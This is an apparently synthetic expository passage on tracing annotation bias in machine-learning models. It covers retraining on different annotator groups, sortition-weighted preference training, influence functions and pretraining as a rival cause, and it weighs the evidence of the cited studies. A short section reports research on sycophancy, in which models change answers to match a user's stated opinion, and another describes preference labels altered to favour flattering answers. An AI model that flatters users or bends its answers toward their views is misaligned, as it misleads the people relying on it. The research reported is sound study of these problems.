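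Varying the seed measures only the randomness of training. All five runs use labels from the same people, so they show that these labels changed the model, but another sample of AAE speakers might have changed it less. To include that uncertainty, the investigator can draw different annotators from each pool for each run. The investigator can also split one pool in half at random and train a model on each half's labels. If those two models also differ by 4 points, the difference between the pools is no larger than the difference between two random groups from the same pool.

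### Whose ratings train the chatbot

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of retraining experiments of this kind with real people's ratings. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. The answers came from a chatbot without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to play a role, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

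The team then trained seven open-weight language models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair it minimises

−ln σ(s(preferred answer) − s(rejected answer))

where s is the log of how much more probable an answer has become since training began, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Training therefore makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The preferred answer was the one that participants had rated better on the trait in question.

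Finally, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the trained models' answers. It scored toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent. The table compares the first group in each row with the second.

| Groups and trait | Raters: odds of a higher rating | Trained models: difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, toxicity | 1.22 times | −0.035 |
| Liberals and conservatives, emotional awareness | 0.79 times | +0.049 |
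| White and Black raters, emotional awareness | 0.70 times | +0.046 |

All three differences between models are statistically significant. An effect of 0.049 means that about 5 more answers in 100 counted as emotionally aware.

The paper reports odds ratios as if they were percentage differences between raters. For example, it describes an odds ratio of 1.44 by saying that Black participants' emotional-awareness ratings were 44% higher than White participants'. If White raters agreed that 40% of answers were emotionally aware, that odds ratio would put the figure for Black raters at about 49%. The abstract also gives conservatives' emotional-awareness figure as 27.9%, which is the figure for sensitivity, instead of 27%.

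The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings, so the amount of data does not explain the effects. But each person rated five answers drawn at random, so the two groups rated largely different answers. The sets were also small, with the 138 Black participants supplying only about 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The effects were consistent across the seven models, which suggests that they do not depend on the choice of model. All seven were trained on the same two sets of ratings, however, so a chance difference in who rated which answers would affect every model. Ali and colleagues do not report repeating the training with other seeds or other samples of raters.

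### Higher ratings, lower scores

Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on White and liberal participants' ratings came out as more emotionally aware. An investigator with only the ratings would probably have guessed the opposite. Investigators therefore can't tell from the direction of a difference in labels which way the outputs will differ, unless they retrain the model or have a good estimate of what retraining would produce.

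Ali and colleagues attribute the effects to differences in how groups evaluate harm and emotional quality, but this doesn't explain the reversal. Several hypotheses might explain it, but the experiments don't show which is correct.

One possible explanation is that DPO learns from comparisons. If one rater gives two answers 4 and 2 and another gives them 5 and 3, both produce the same training pair, so a group's general generosity cancels out. DPO learns only which answers the group prefers, which a difference in average ratings doesn't show. This would explain why higher ratings needn't lead to higher scores, but not why they led to lower ones.

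Generous ratings may also give a model less to learn from. If a group considers most answers emotionally aware, its ratings bunch near the top of the scale and separate good answers from mediocre ones less clearly. The toxicity result fits this explanation, since women were the stricter group and their ratings produced the less toxic models. But if the direction were random, all three comparisons would favour the stricter group one time in eight. The agreement figures add little evidence, because the researchers report agreement within groups only for toxicity, where it was higher among Black raters (alpha of 0.44) than among White raters (0.35).

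A third possibility is that the judge's ratings reflect one group's standards. Occhipinti and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models' ratings were closer to White annotators' than to Black annotators'. If GPT-4o-mini leans the same way, it would score models trained on White raters' preferences higher, even if Black raters would find the other models more emotionally aware.

The judge may also be measuring something broader than emotional awareness. Models trained only on toxicity ratings scored 0.068 higher on emotional awareness than untrained models, and those trained on emotional-awareness ratings scored 0.083 higher, but the difference between the two gains was not significant. Much of what the judge counted as awareness may have been the absence of abuse. Human raters also labelled as toxic 20.8% of the answers they rated emotionally aware, so they did not treat toxicity and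 emotional awareness as opposites.

Chance, or the different answers that each group happened to rate, could also have contributed.

### What a language-model judge can hide

Two human experts checked the judge on 50 answers, and the average agreement was 85%. With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower, a margin more than twice the size of the effects under study.

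Random mistakes by a judge would make the measured effects too small. If the judge were right 85% of the time whether or not an answer was emotionally aware, a true difference of 7 points between two models would appear as 0.70 × 7 = 4.9 points. Mistakes that depend on an answer's style are more serious because they can create a difference where there is none. If training on one group's ratings makes a chatbot write longer or more formal answers, and the judge mistakes formality for emotional awareness, the chatbot's score will rise even if its answers are no more emotionally aware.

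People and language models may also rate answers by different criteria. Petrova and colleagues cite research in which people favoured answers that agreed with their own stance and were less sensitive to errors, while advanced models put more weight on correctness and harmlessness. In their comparison of chatbots, they relied on people for the rankings and used language models for supporting tasks, such as flagging low-effort messages and analysing the conversations afterwards.

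The simplest remedy would be to show both models' answers to new raters from both groups, without revealing which model wrote each answer. If Black raters preferred the model trained on Black raters' ratings and White raters preferred the other, the apparent reversal would come from whose standard the judge applied. If everyone preferred the same model, the training labels would have to explain the reversal.

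Ali and colleagues measured how toxic or aware the models were on average. They did not test whether any model treated women and men, or speakers of different dialects, unequally, so none of these comparisons measures an output bias directly.

### Rating scales and ways of combining ratings

The same team also varied the rating scale and the aggregation rule, always using toxicity ratings and DPO. The table shows how much each version of the labels reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

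| Version of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating, agree or disagree only | −0.198 |
| One average rating per answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote per answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating per answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22% more than the two-point scale. But the researchers created the shorter scales by converting the five-point ratings, and for the two-point version they dropped every neutral rating, which also left it with fewer labels. The experiment therefore shows the effect of discarding detail after collection. People who had only two options from the start might have answered differently.

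Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, because keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting. The number of labels complicates this comparison too. Combining the 5,475 toxicity ratings into one label per answer left only 1,761 labels. Requiring full agreement left only about 260, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of answers, so the weak result of −0.039 is unsurprising.

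Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both give one label per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229 and majority voting by 0.158, so the rule for combining ratings seems to matter. Majority voting did little better than picking one rater, possibly because each answer had only three raters on average and five possible ratings. There is often no majority in that case, and the researchers broke ties at random, whereas an average keeps some information from every rater.

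The choice of training method had a larger effect than any of the differences between annotator groups. When the researchers combined toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation reduced it by 0.020. That difference of 0.139 is about four times the difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings. If an investigator changed the annotators and the training method together, the method's effect could easily mask the annotators' effect.

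### A panel drawn by lot

An investigator can also ask what would change if the whole pool of annotators resembled the public, rather than comparing groups. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested this with sortition, the selection of a citizens' assembly by lottery. They used preferences from 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset, which records each person's background and ratings of chatbot answers.

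The lottery selects panels of 145 people that roughly match US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. It also makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The average chance is about 10%, but it is higher for people from scarce groups because every valid panel must include some of them.

The researchers used the lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" is a single draw, and the model learns only from those 145 people. The "soft panel" keeps everyone and weights each person's comparisons by their chance of selection:

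loss = Σᵢ πᵢLᵢ / Σᵢ πᵢ

Here πᵢ is person i's chance of being selected and Lᵢ is the average training loss on that person's comparisons. The idea is similar to that of PAIR, which copies labels from under-represented groups.

The team trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO and gave every version the same number of training updates. They evaluated the models using 75 principles that a broadly representative sample of about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers.

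| Training data | People | Comparisons | Wins against unweighted training (8-billion-parameter model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 52.0% |
| One panel drawn by lot | 145 | 5,737 | 61.8% |

The order was the same in the two smaller models. The gain from weighting is small, but its 95% confidence interval (50.6% to 53.4%) excludes a tie.

The demographic weights may not explain all of the gain, because the soft panel also changes how much each person counts. In the unweighted version, someone who supplied 100 comparisons counted ten times as much as someone who supplied 10, and the soft panel removes that imbalance. A third version that counted everyone equally, without demographic weights, would have separated the effects of the two changes.

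The hard panel's larger gain is harder to explain, because Sana and colleagues prove that the average loss over all possible panels equals the soft-panel loss. Both versions therefore aim at the same mix of people, so representativeness alone doesn't explain why the hard panel did so much better. The 145 people may have been a lucky draw. The model also went through the panel's comparisons about 20 times, versus twice for the full dataset, and its parameters moved further from their starting point. Shortening the training to equalise that movement narrowed the gaps slightly but left the order unchanged. The obvious next test is to draw ten panels and train a model on each.

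The confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty, since they reflect variation between questions and rankings, not between panels or training runs. Relying on a single judge, GPT-5.2, is another weakness. Its repeated rankings agreed well with each other, but that shows only that it is consistent. It also preferred the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time, which is a mild tendency, but an advantage of 52.0% is also small.

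### Estimating the effect of one label

Retraining works for comparing a few label sets, but not for finding the individual labels behind a bias, because testing each of 100,000 labels separately would take 100,000 training runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) cites the amount of computation as the reason for estimating effects instead of retraining to measure them.

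An influence function starts from a finished model and calculates how its parameters would shift if one training example counted slightly more. For any quantity Q that depends smoothly on the model, the influence of example z is

I(z) = −∇Q(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The other parts are:

- ∇ℓ(z, θ), the gradient of the training loss on z. It gives the direction in which the parameters would move to fit z worse, so the minus sign turns it into the direction that fits z better.
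- H, the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the finished model. If moving the parameters would greatly increase the loss on the rest of the data, one example can't move them far.
- ∇Q(θ), which measures how Q responds when the parameters move.

A positive result means that giving z more weight would increase Q. Dividing the result by −n, where n is the number of training examples, gives an estimate of how much removing z would change Q.

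For example, suppose 100 training comments contain a phrase that is common in AAE, and annotators labelled 40 of them toxic. A model with one parameter, p, gives every comment with the phrase the score p and minimises the average of (p − y)²/2, where y is 1 for a toxic label and 0 for a harmless one. The best p is the share of toxic labels, 0.40. The gradient for a comment labelled toxic is then 0.40 − 1 = −0.60, and H is 1. If Q is p, the formula predicts that removing this comment changes p by −0.60/100 = −0.006. The real change is from 40/100 to 39/99, or about −0.0061.

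For tracing label bias, changing a label is more relevant than removing an example. The estimated change in Q is then

(1/n) ∇Q(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇ℓ(old label) − ∇ℓ(new label))

Changing one toxic label to harmless gives (−0.60 − 0.40)/100 = −0.01. This is exactly right, since p falls from 40/100 to 39/100.

### From one score to a gap between groups

To study an output bias, the investigator sets Q to a measure of disparity that changes smoothly, as the formula requires. One such measure is D, the model's average score for harmless AAE comments minus its average score for other harmless comments. The gap in false positive rates is unsuitable because these rates jump when a score crosses the threshold. Suppose the phrase appears in 50% of the harmless AAE comments in the test set and 10% of the others. D then changes by 0.40 (0.50 − 0.10) times the change in p. Relabelling one comment as harmless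 lowers p by 0.01 and therefore D by 0.004, so relabelling 20 of them would lower D by 0.08.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a label's influence on error rates and calibration within each group. Subtracting one group's result from another's gives the label's influence on the gap between them.

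They first measured how label errors affect different groups by flipping up to 30% of labels at random in a set of online comments and several datasets about people's income, employment and credit. Errors in the training labels changed calibration error by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest. Errors in the test labels had the same effect, even though the model stayed the same. For one income dataset, flipping 10% of test labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%. D also depends on test labels, so if those labels are biased, a ranking by influence will identify the wrong training examples.

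Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels didn't remove the difference. On an image dataset in which the minority group made up 30%, these methods kept calibration stable for the majority until more than a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority got worse even when few labels were wrong.

The team then tried to find the flipped labels by checking the 50 training examples with the highest estimated effect on calibration. This method found flipped labels 10–40% better than baselines such as ranking examples by how badly the model fitted them. In a further test with 20% of training labels flipped, the team automatically reversed the labels of the most influential 20% of examples and trained a simple model a little longer. Calibration improved for every group, and most for the smallest.

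In that last test, the researchers knew how many labels were wrong and reversed the same number, but real investigators don't know how many errors there are. The errors were also introduced at random, and consistent misreadings of a dialect would be harder to find. The guarantee that relabelling improves calibration assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which large neural networks don't have.

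### Changing more than the label

Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, extend the method to other properties of an example, which they call concepts. Their estimate compares the original example with a version with one concept changed. The concept can be the label, the person's group or a feature such as age, so the method can help compare bad labels with other possible causes of unfairness.

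Changing someone's group is harder than changing a label, because income, occupation and other features may depend on the group. Yao and Liu train a second model to turn, say, a woman's record into a plausible man's record, then use the original model to label it. The quality of the result depends on how realistic the generated record is.

The researchers replaced the examples that had the highest estimated influence, retrained ten times and measured the gaps between groups. Changing labels worked very well on real datasets but not on artificial data with clean labels. When they added wrong labels to the artificial data, changing labels became more effective. They take this as a sign that wrong labels contribute to unfairness in the real datasets. Another possible explanation is that changing correct labels can also narrow the gap in demographic parity, one of their measures, if the groups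 really differ.

On COMPAS, a dataset about defendants and reoffending, the estimated changes in demographic parity had a roughly linear relationship with the actual changes, which is encouraging for small models trained on tabular data.

### How well the estimates hold for large models

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, but training of large models usually stops before that. The Hessian is also too large to compute in full. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

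In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether three approximations of influence identify the training examples that shaped a model's behaviour. They first trained models with and without all sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, to find out which behaviour the models learned from those sentences. They then applied the approximations to GPT-2-type models, which are small by current standards. On average, the examples ranked as influential were relevant, but many did not contain the property itself, and the results varied with the property, model size and method.

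Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another study, an influence method was worse than keyword search at finding examples that stated a fact.

Part of the difficulty is choosing Q, which is usually the model's loss on a test example. With that choice, a harmless AAE comment about basketball might bring up other comments about basketball that have no connection to how annotators treated the dialect. *Concept Influence* (2026), like related work, makes Q a measure of a concept instead of the loss on particular words. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this finds examples with the target trait more directly. For label bias, the equivalent Q is the gap between matched texts in two dialects, so that the shared topic largely cancels out.

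Luo and colleagues tested whether acting on influence scores has the predicted effect. They studied how often four open-weight models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, declined to answer questions that had no answer. For each model, they selected the 2.5% of training examples that, according to the scores, should have strengthened this behaviour most and the 2.5% that should have weakened it most. The influence formula describes the effect of reweighting or deleting examples, but doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them gave weak and inconsistent results, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights did no better.

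Replacing the answers in the same examples with refusals made the models decline more often, and replacing them with attempts to answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were strong, and much larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples. Influence scores therefore seem better at finding examples worth changing than at predicting what a change will do. Changing a label is more like rewriting an answer than deleting an example, so the result is mildly encouraging for tracing label bias, although the experiment didn't involve annotators' labels.

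A reasonable procedure for a large model is to choose a set of labels by influence, have people check them, correct the wrong ones and retrain. The control is a second model retrained after people check and correct an equally large random set in the same way. If the two models improve equally, ranking labels by influence was no better than choosing them at random.

### Influential labels can be correct

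Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They changed 6.56% of the preference labels in one training set to favour longer answers, and 4.17% in another to favour flattering ones. For Q, they used the model's loss on a separate set of comparisons in which the better answer was short, or free of flattery. Ranking labels by influence identified the altered ones better than several other methods, including asking GPT-4o. The same approach could be used to look for dialect bias in labels, using comparisons in which AAE speakers had preferred an answer in AAE.

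But when Min and colleagues had people check 100 influential labels from the original dataset, the checkers considered only 47 of them wrong. Automatically reversing all 100 would have introduced more errors than it removed.

This happens because the formula uses the text and the label but no information about whether the label is right. In the example with 100 comments, suppose 25 of the 40 toxic labels are correct and 15 are not. All 40 have the same influence because the model gives these comments the same score, so relabelling any one of them reduces D by 0.004. An investigator who worked down the list until the gap disappeared could easily reverse correct labels as well, and the model would then miss real abuse.

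A correct label can also have a large influence because it is rare. If only three comments in a dialect are labelled "harmless", each has a large effect on how the model scores that dialect. These may be the most valuable labels in the dataset, but a ranking by size of influence alone would put them at the top of a list of suspect labels. The sign of their influence on D would show that they narrow the gap.

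Wrong labels, however, can each have little influence if there are many of them. With 10,000 comments containing the phrase instead of 100, relabelling one would change p by only 0.0001. If annotators had wrongly marked 4,000 of them as toxic, each label would look unimportant, but together they would raise p by 0.40. Confident learning has a similar weakness when most of a group's labels are wrong in the same way.

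With annotator-level labels, an investigator can add up the estimated influence of all labels from one annotator, one group of annotators or one version of the instructions. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by De-Arteaga and colleagues that used influence functions to estimate how individual labellers affect a model's predictions. Adding these estimates is exact in the one-parameter example, but in a large network, changing thousands of labels can move the parameters far beyond the range where the estimate is accurate. An investigator can use the total to choose which group's labels to test first, then measure their effect by retraining without them or with replacements from other annotators. Dividing the bias between several causes is a separate problem.

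## Ruling out causes outside annotation

Retraining a model with changed labels can show that the labels affect its bias, but they may account for only part of it. The choice of texts, the pretraining of the underlying language model and the way an investigator measures the bias can also contribute. Some of these causes produce the same figures in a finished dataset as biased labels do, so distinguishing them from biased labels requires evidence from outside the dataset.

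### Three ways to get 20%

Suppose annotators labelled 20% of one group's texts as offensive. At least three situations would produce this figure:

- A real difference: the dataset is a fair sample, and 20% of the group's texts are offensive.
- Mislabelling: 10% are offensive, and annotators wrongly flag one in nine of the rest, which adds another 10%.
- Keyword collection: 10% of what the group writes is offensive, but someone built the dataset by searching for slurs, as with some toxicity datasets, and this doubled the share. The labels are correct.

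More data from the same source would give 20% again. To separate the three, an investigator can relabel the existing texts by the stated standard, draw a new random sample of what the group writes, or do both.

| Share labelled offensive | Real difference | Mislabelling | Keyword collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing texts, original labels | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Existing texts, reference labels | 20% | 10% | 20% |
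| New random sample, original procedure | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| New random sample, reference labels | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Relabelling the existing texts exposes mislabelling but can't distinguish a real difference from one created by keyword collection. Reference labels on a new random sample show whether the difference is real, but if it isn't, they can't show whether mislabelling or keyword collection caused it. The test that separates all three with the least work is to draw one new random sample and label it twice, once by the original procedure and once by the stated standard. About 200 texts are usually enough to tell a rate of 10% from one of 20%. Repeating the original procedure is harder, because few old datasets document their instructions and annotators well enough.

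The causes can also occur together. If the values in the four rows are 20%, 14%, 15% and 9%, then the true rate is 9%, keyword collection added about 5 percentage points, and mislabelling added about 6.

The same model score means different things in each situation. Suppose a model trained on this dataset gives a text a score of 0.60, and its scores match the recorded labels well. If the difference is real, the text has a 60% probability of being offensive. If the difference comes from mislabelling spread evenly over harmless texts, the recorded probability r and the true probability t are related by r = t + (1 − t)/9, so the true probability is 55%. If it comes from keyword collection, the search raised the odds of an offensive text from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Assuming it did so evenly, dividing by 2.25 lowers the odds for this text from 1.5 to 0.67, a probability of 40%. A moderator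 who hides texts with a true probability above 50% should leave this one up only in the last case.

### The same problem in medical imaging

Researchers who train models to diagnose disease from scans have described this problem in more general terms. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, start from a patient's true condition Z, which nobody observes directly, and a recorded label Y, which stands in for it. They divide what a scan contains into signs of the disease, X_Z, and signs of the patient's group, X_A. By their definition, a dataset is unbiased if

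P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

This means that once the signs of disease are known, the signs of group membership add no information about the label. The condition can fail in three basic ways. The last column of the table gives equivalents for offensive language.

| Disparity | What differs between groups | Medical example | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the condition is in the data | Unequal access to dermatologists affects whose skin lesions appear | A real difference, or keyword collection |
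| Presentation | What the condition looks like | Clinics refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease | Speakers of two dialects express hostility in different words |
| Annotation | The criteria for the label | A language model extracts diagnoses from reports and does worse in Spanish than in English | Annotators misread a dialect |

A prevalence disparity may also be something a model should learn. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a model that ignored signs of age would diagnose it less accurately. Unequal access to a clinic can produce the same kind of correlation between group and disease, but a model shouldn't apply it to patients who have equal access. Jones and colleagues stress that observational data alone can't distinguish these two cases. They judge whether a difference is fair by asking whether it would persist in an unbiased setting where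 people might use the model.

The remedies differ as well. The researchers suggest addressing an unfair prevalence disparity by collecting more data or rebalancing the existing data. They see no solution to an unfair annotation disparity without strong assumptions about the errors, and advise relabelling the data under one consistent policy. They also warn that evaluation results are hard to interpret in this case because there is no reliable standard to test against.

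In medicine, a biopsy or a patient's later health can sometimes settle what a scan showed, regardless of who labelled it. Offensiveness has no comparable test, so the outside evidence has to come from people whose judgement represents the stated standard.

### When biased labels do little damage

An investigator cannot infer label quality from the size of a model's bias. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) shows that identical label errors can cause very different amounts of harm, depending on how easily a model can recognise the affected group.

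They write a model's prediction for image x as an average over groups a:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) p(a | x)

Suppose annotators miss a quarter of the disease cases in a group that makes up half of all patients, and label the other half correctly. A patient in the first group with a 60% probability of disease then has only a 45% probability of being labelled diseased. If the scan reveals the patient's group, the model learns the 45% and predicts "healthy". If the scan contains no sign of the group, the model averages both groups' labels. The correct labels raise its estimate to 52.5%, so it predicts "diseased".

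To test this, the researchers wrongly marked 25% of one group's positive cases as negative in eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute. For each combination, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on clean labels. They used AUC to measure how recognisable the groups were, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for a patient's sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination with an AUC below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy for the affected group generally fell more the more recognisable the group was.

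The datasets differed in other ways, such as scan type and disease, so recognisability may not explain the whole pattern. But a model's equal treatment of groups is clearly weak evidence that its labels are sound. The protection may also disappear if someone retrains the model on data in which the group is easier to recognise. Text models probably get little of this protection for dialect, because the dialect is in the words themselves.

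### Pretraining as a rival cause

Most current classifiers and reward models are built on a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. If that text contains few examples of how a community talks, or many hostile remarks about it, the model can be biased before anyone collects labels.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, suspect that this explains a pattern they found in four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. They had the models label texts from four content moderation datasets, then scored how far each prediction clashed with each annotator's label. An annotator's profile consists of the quartiles of these scores, while a model's profile uses only its "ghost predictions", labels that none of the annotators gave. For one dataset, they ranked the annotators by how closely their profiles resembled the model's and looked at which groups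 appeared in the closest quarter.

If group membership made no difference, about 25% of each group would be there. Among men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, the figure was about 21.5% whenever the model's profile came from one of the other three datasets. This was the lowest of the ten groups compared, although it was the largest group. Lai and colleagues conclude that all four models are misaligned with this group and that recruiting more diverse annotators is unlikely to help if the bias comes from pretraining.

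The result is much weaker than this conclusion suggests. There were 169 men in the group, so the standard error of a 25% share is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 169) ≈ 0.033

or about 3 points. A share of 21.5% is only one standard error below the expected value. When someone compares ten groups of similar size, the lowest will on average be about 1.5 standard errors below it by chance alone.

The researchers emphasise that the figure stayed between 21.3% and 21.8% across four models and three datasets. But all twelve results come from ranking the same people, so a chance feature of these men's labels would appear in every one. When the models' profiles came from the annotators' own dataset, the share ranged from 13.0% for the smallest Llama model to 27.2% for a larger one. The 13.0% is hard to explain by chance, but the 27.2% is above the expected share, which doesn't fit a bias common to all models.

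It is also unclear what a close match means. A model's profile includes only predictions that no annotator shared, so an annotator might resemble the profile by disagreeing with the model in a similar pattern. The paper treats closeness as alignment, but it also states that the Ghost Annotator can identify the human moderators a model *least* resembles. If a close match indicates the moderators a model least resembles, the young African men would be among the annotators the models resembled more.

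Even a solid result would not identify pretraining as the cause, because all four models had also been through instruction tuning, which could have produced the same pattern. The researchers prompted the models but did not train them on these annotators' labels, so the number of young African men in the pool could not have influenced the models. That number is therefore not evidence of whether training on their labels would make a difference.

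### Evidence that the base model matters

Other experiments give stronger evidence that pretraining is a source of bias, although for different kinds of bias. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

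To test whether the preference labels caused the gap between Llama and Gemma, the team trained its own reward models on both, using the same labels and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the others after that many. The same difference between Llama and Gemma appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying models, including versions without instruction tuning, which supports the view that it comes from pretraining.

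Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, went further by training two open language models, OLMo and T5, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, using three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to prefer a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality".

Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale where 0 means overlapping clusters and 1 means perfectly separate ones, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10, compared with 0.03 for instruction data and 0.01 for random grouping. Even 0.10 is close to complete overlap. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which may account for some of the difference between them. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral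 that other developers had tuned.

Some biases arise after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied models that change their answer because of a hint in the prompt, such as the user's own opinion. Base models almost never did this, but they contained a faint internal signal related to these biases, which alignment tuning made three to five times stronger. An investigator therefore can't assume that a bias comes from pretraining just because other biases do.

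The stages are also hard to separate. The same paper notes that Qwen's developers used instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. Other developers filter pretraining text with Perspective. If such a filter removes harmless text in a dialect because annotators mislabelled similar texts years earlier, the resulting pretraining bias also comes from labelling.

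But pretraining can't explain every disparity. The classifiers that Davidson and colleagues trained in 2019 used no pretrained language model and still flagged more tweets in black-aligned language, so the labels and the selection of tweets are likelier causes in that case.

### Crossing base models with label sets

An investigator can separate the effects of pretraining and labelling by varying both in one experiment. This takes two base models and two sets of labels for the same texts, for example one from the original annotator pool and one from a pool that includes more members of the affected group. Training each base model on each set of labels gives four combinations, and repeating each with five random seeds makes 20 runs. The number of labels should match the real system's, because the results of Christian and colleagues suggest that a base model's influence shrinks as the number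 of labels grows.

Here are invented results for the gap in false positive rates, in percentage points.

| | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | 14 | 10 |
| Base model 2 | 11 | 7 |

The new labels reduce the gap by 4 points with either base model, and changing from base model 1 to base model 2 reduces it by 3 points with either set of labels. If the new labels had helped only base model 1, the two causes would interact, meaning the size of each one's effect would depend on the other.

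The remaining 7 points could come from anything the four combinations have in common, including pretraining. If both base models learned from similar web text, they may share a bias that comparing them cannot detect. Lai and colleagues propose this kind of bias, so crossing Llama and Qwen with two label sets could show whether labels matter but could not rule pretraining in or out.

A decisive test of their hypothesis would have to change the pretraining text. Researchers could pretrain two copies of a small model on the same corpus, replacing part of it in one copy with text from sub-Saharan Africa. They could then train versions of each copy with and without labels from young men in the region, and measure each version's agreement with other men from the same group. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora but rejected it as too expensive. A small model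 would cost less, but the result might not hold for larger ones.

### Dividing credit between causes that interact

When causes interact, their separate effects don't add up to their joint effect. Suppose a toxicity model has a 12-point gap in false positive rates. Retraining on labels from a new annotator pool reduces the gap by 4 points and new instructions reduce it by 5, but both changes together reduce it by 7, not 9. This could happen if some annotators from the old pool misread the old instructions, because either change would then correct the same mistakes.

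The reduction in the gap attributed to the pool depends on the order of the changes. Changing the pool first reduces the gap by 4 points, from 12 to 8, while changing it second reduces the gap by 2, from 7 to 5. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing the proceeds of cooperation, averages the pool's contribution over all possible orders.

| Order | Credit to the pool | Credit to the instructions |
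|---|---|---|
| Pool first | 4 | 3 |
| Instructions first | 2 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 4 |

The credits add up to the 7 points that the two changes removed. The other 5 points of the original gap remain unexplained. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) gives the same reason for using Shapley values, which is that the answer otherwise depends on the order of the changes.

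Averaging over orders divides responsibility fairly, but the average isn't always the most useful figure. A developer who can make only one change should compare the single effects, 4 and 5 points. A developer who has already rewritten the instructions should expect only 2 more points from a new pool. Changing the pool doesn't produce the 3 points that the Shapley value assigns to it in either order.

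The division also depends on how the investigator defines the causes. Suppose the instructions consist of a definition and a set of examples, and the 2-point overlap with the pool appears only when both parts change. Treating the definition and the examples as separate causes splits the overlap three ways instead of two, which raises the pool's credit from 3 points to about 3.3, although the pool has not changed.

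Small differences in credit are hard to establish. In this example, the difference between the two Shapley values equals the difference between the gaps after each single change, 8 − 7 = 1 point. If each gap has a standard error of 1 point, the standard error of this difference is about 1.4 points, so the investigator couldn't say which cause mattered more. The number of training runs also grows quickly, because n causes require 2ⁿ combinations. Five causes, with five seeds per combination, would take 160 runs.

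Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, avoid retraining by applying Shapley values to a finished model whose performance differs between two sets of data. They reweight the data to simulate changing the process that produced it one part at a time. Shapley values can divide the difference in performance among known causes but can't reveal how the data came about, so the method requires knowing which variables influence which others. In one of their examples, a simple model's error increases by exactly the same amount whether the distribution of inputs or the distribution of labels has shifted, so the error alone can't show which shift caused the increase.

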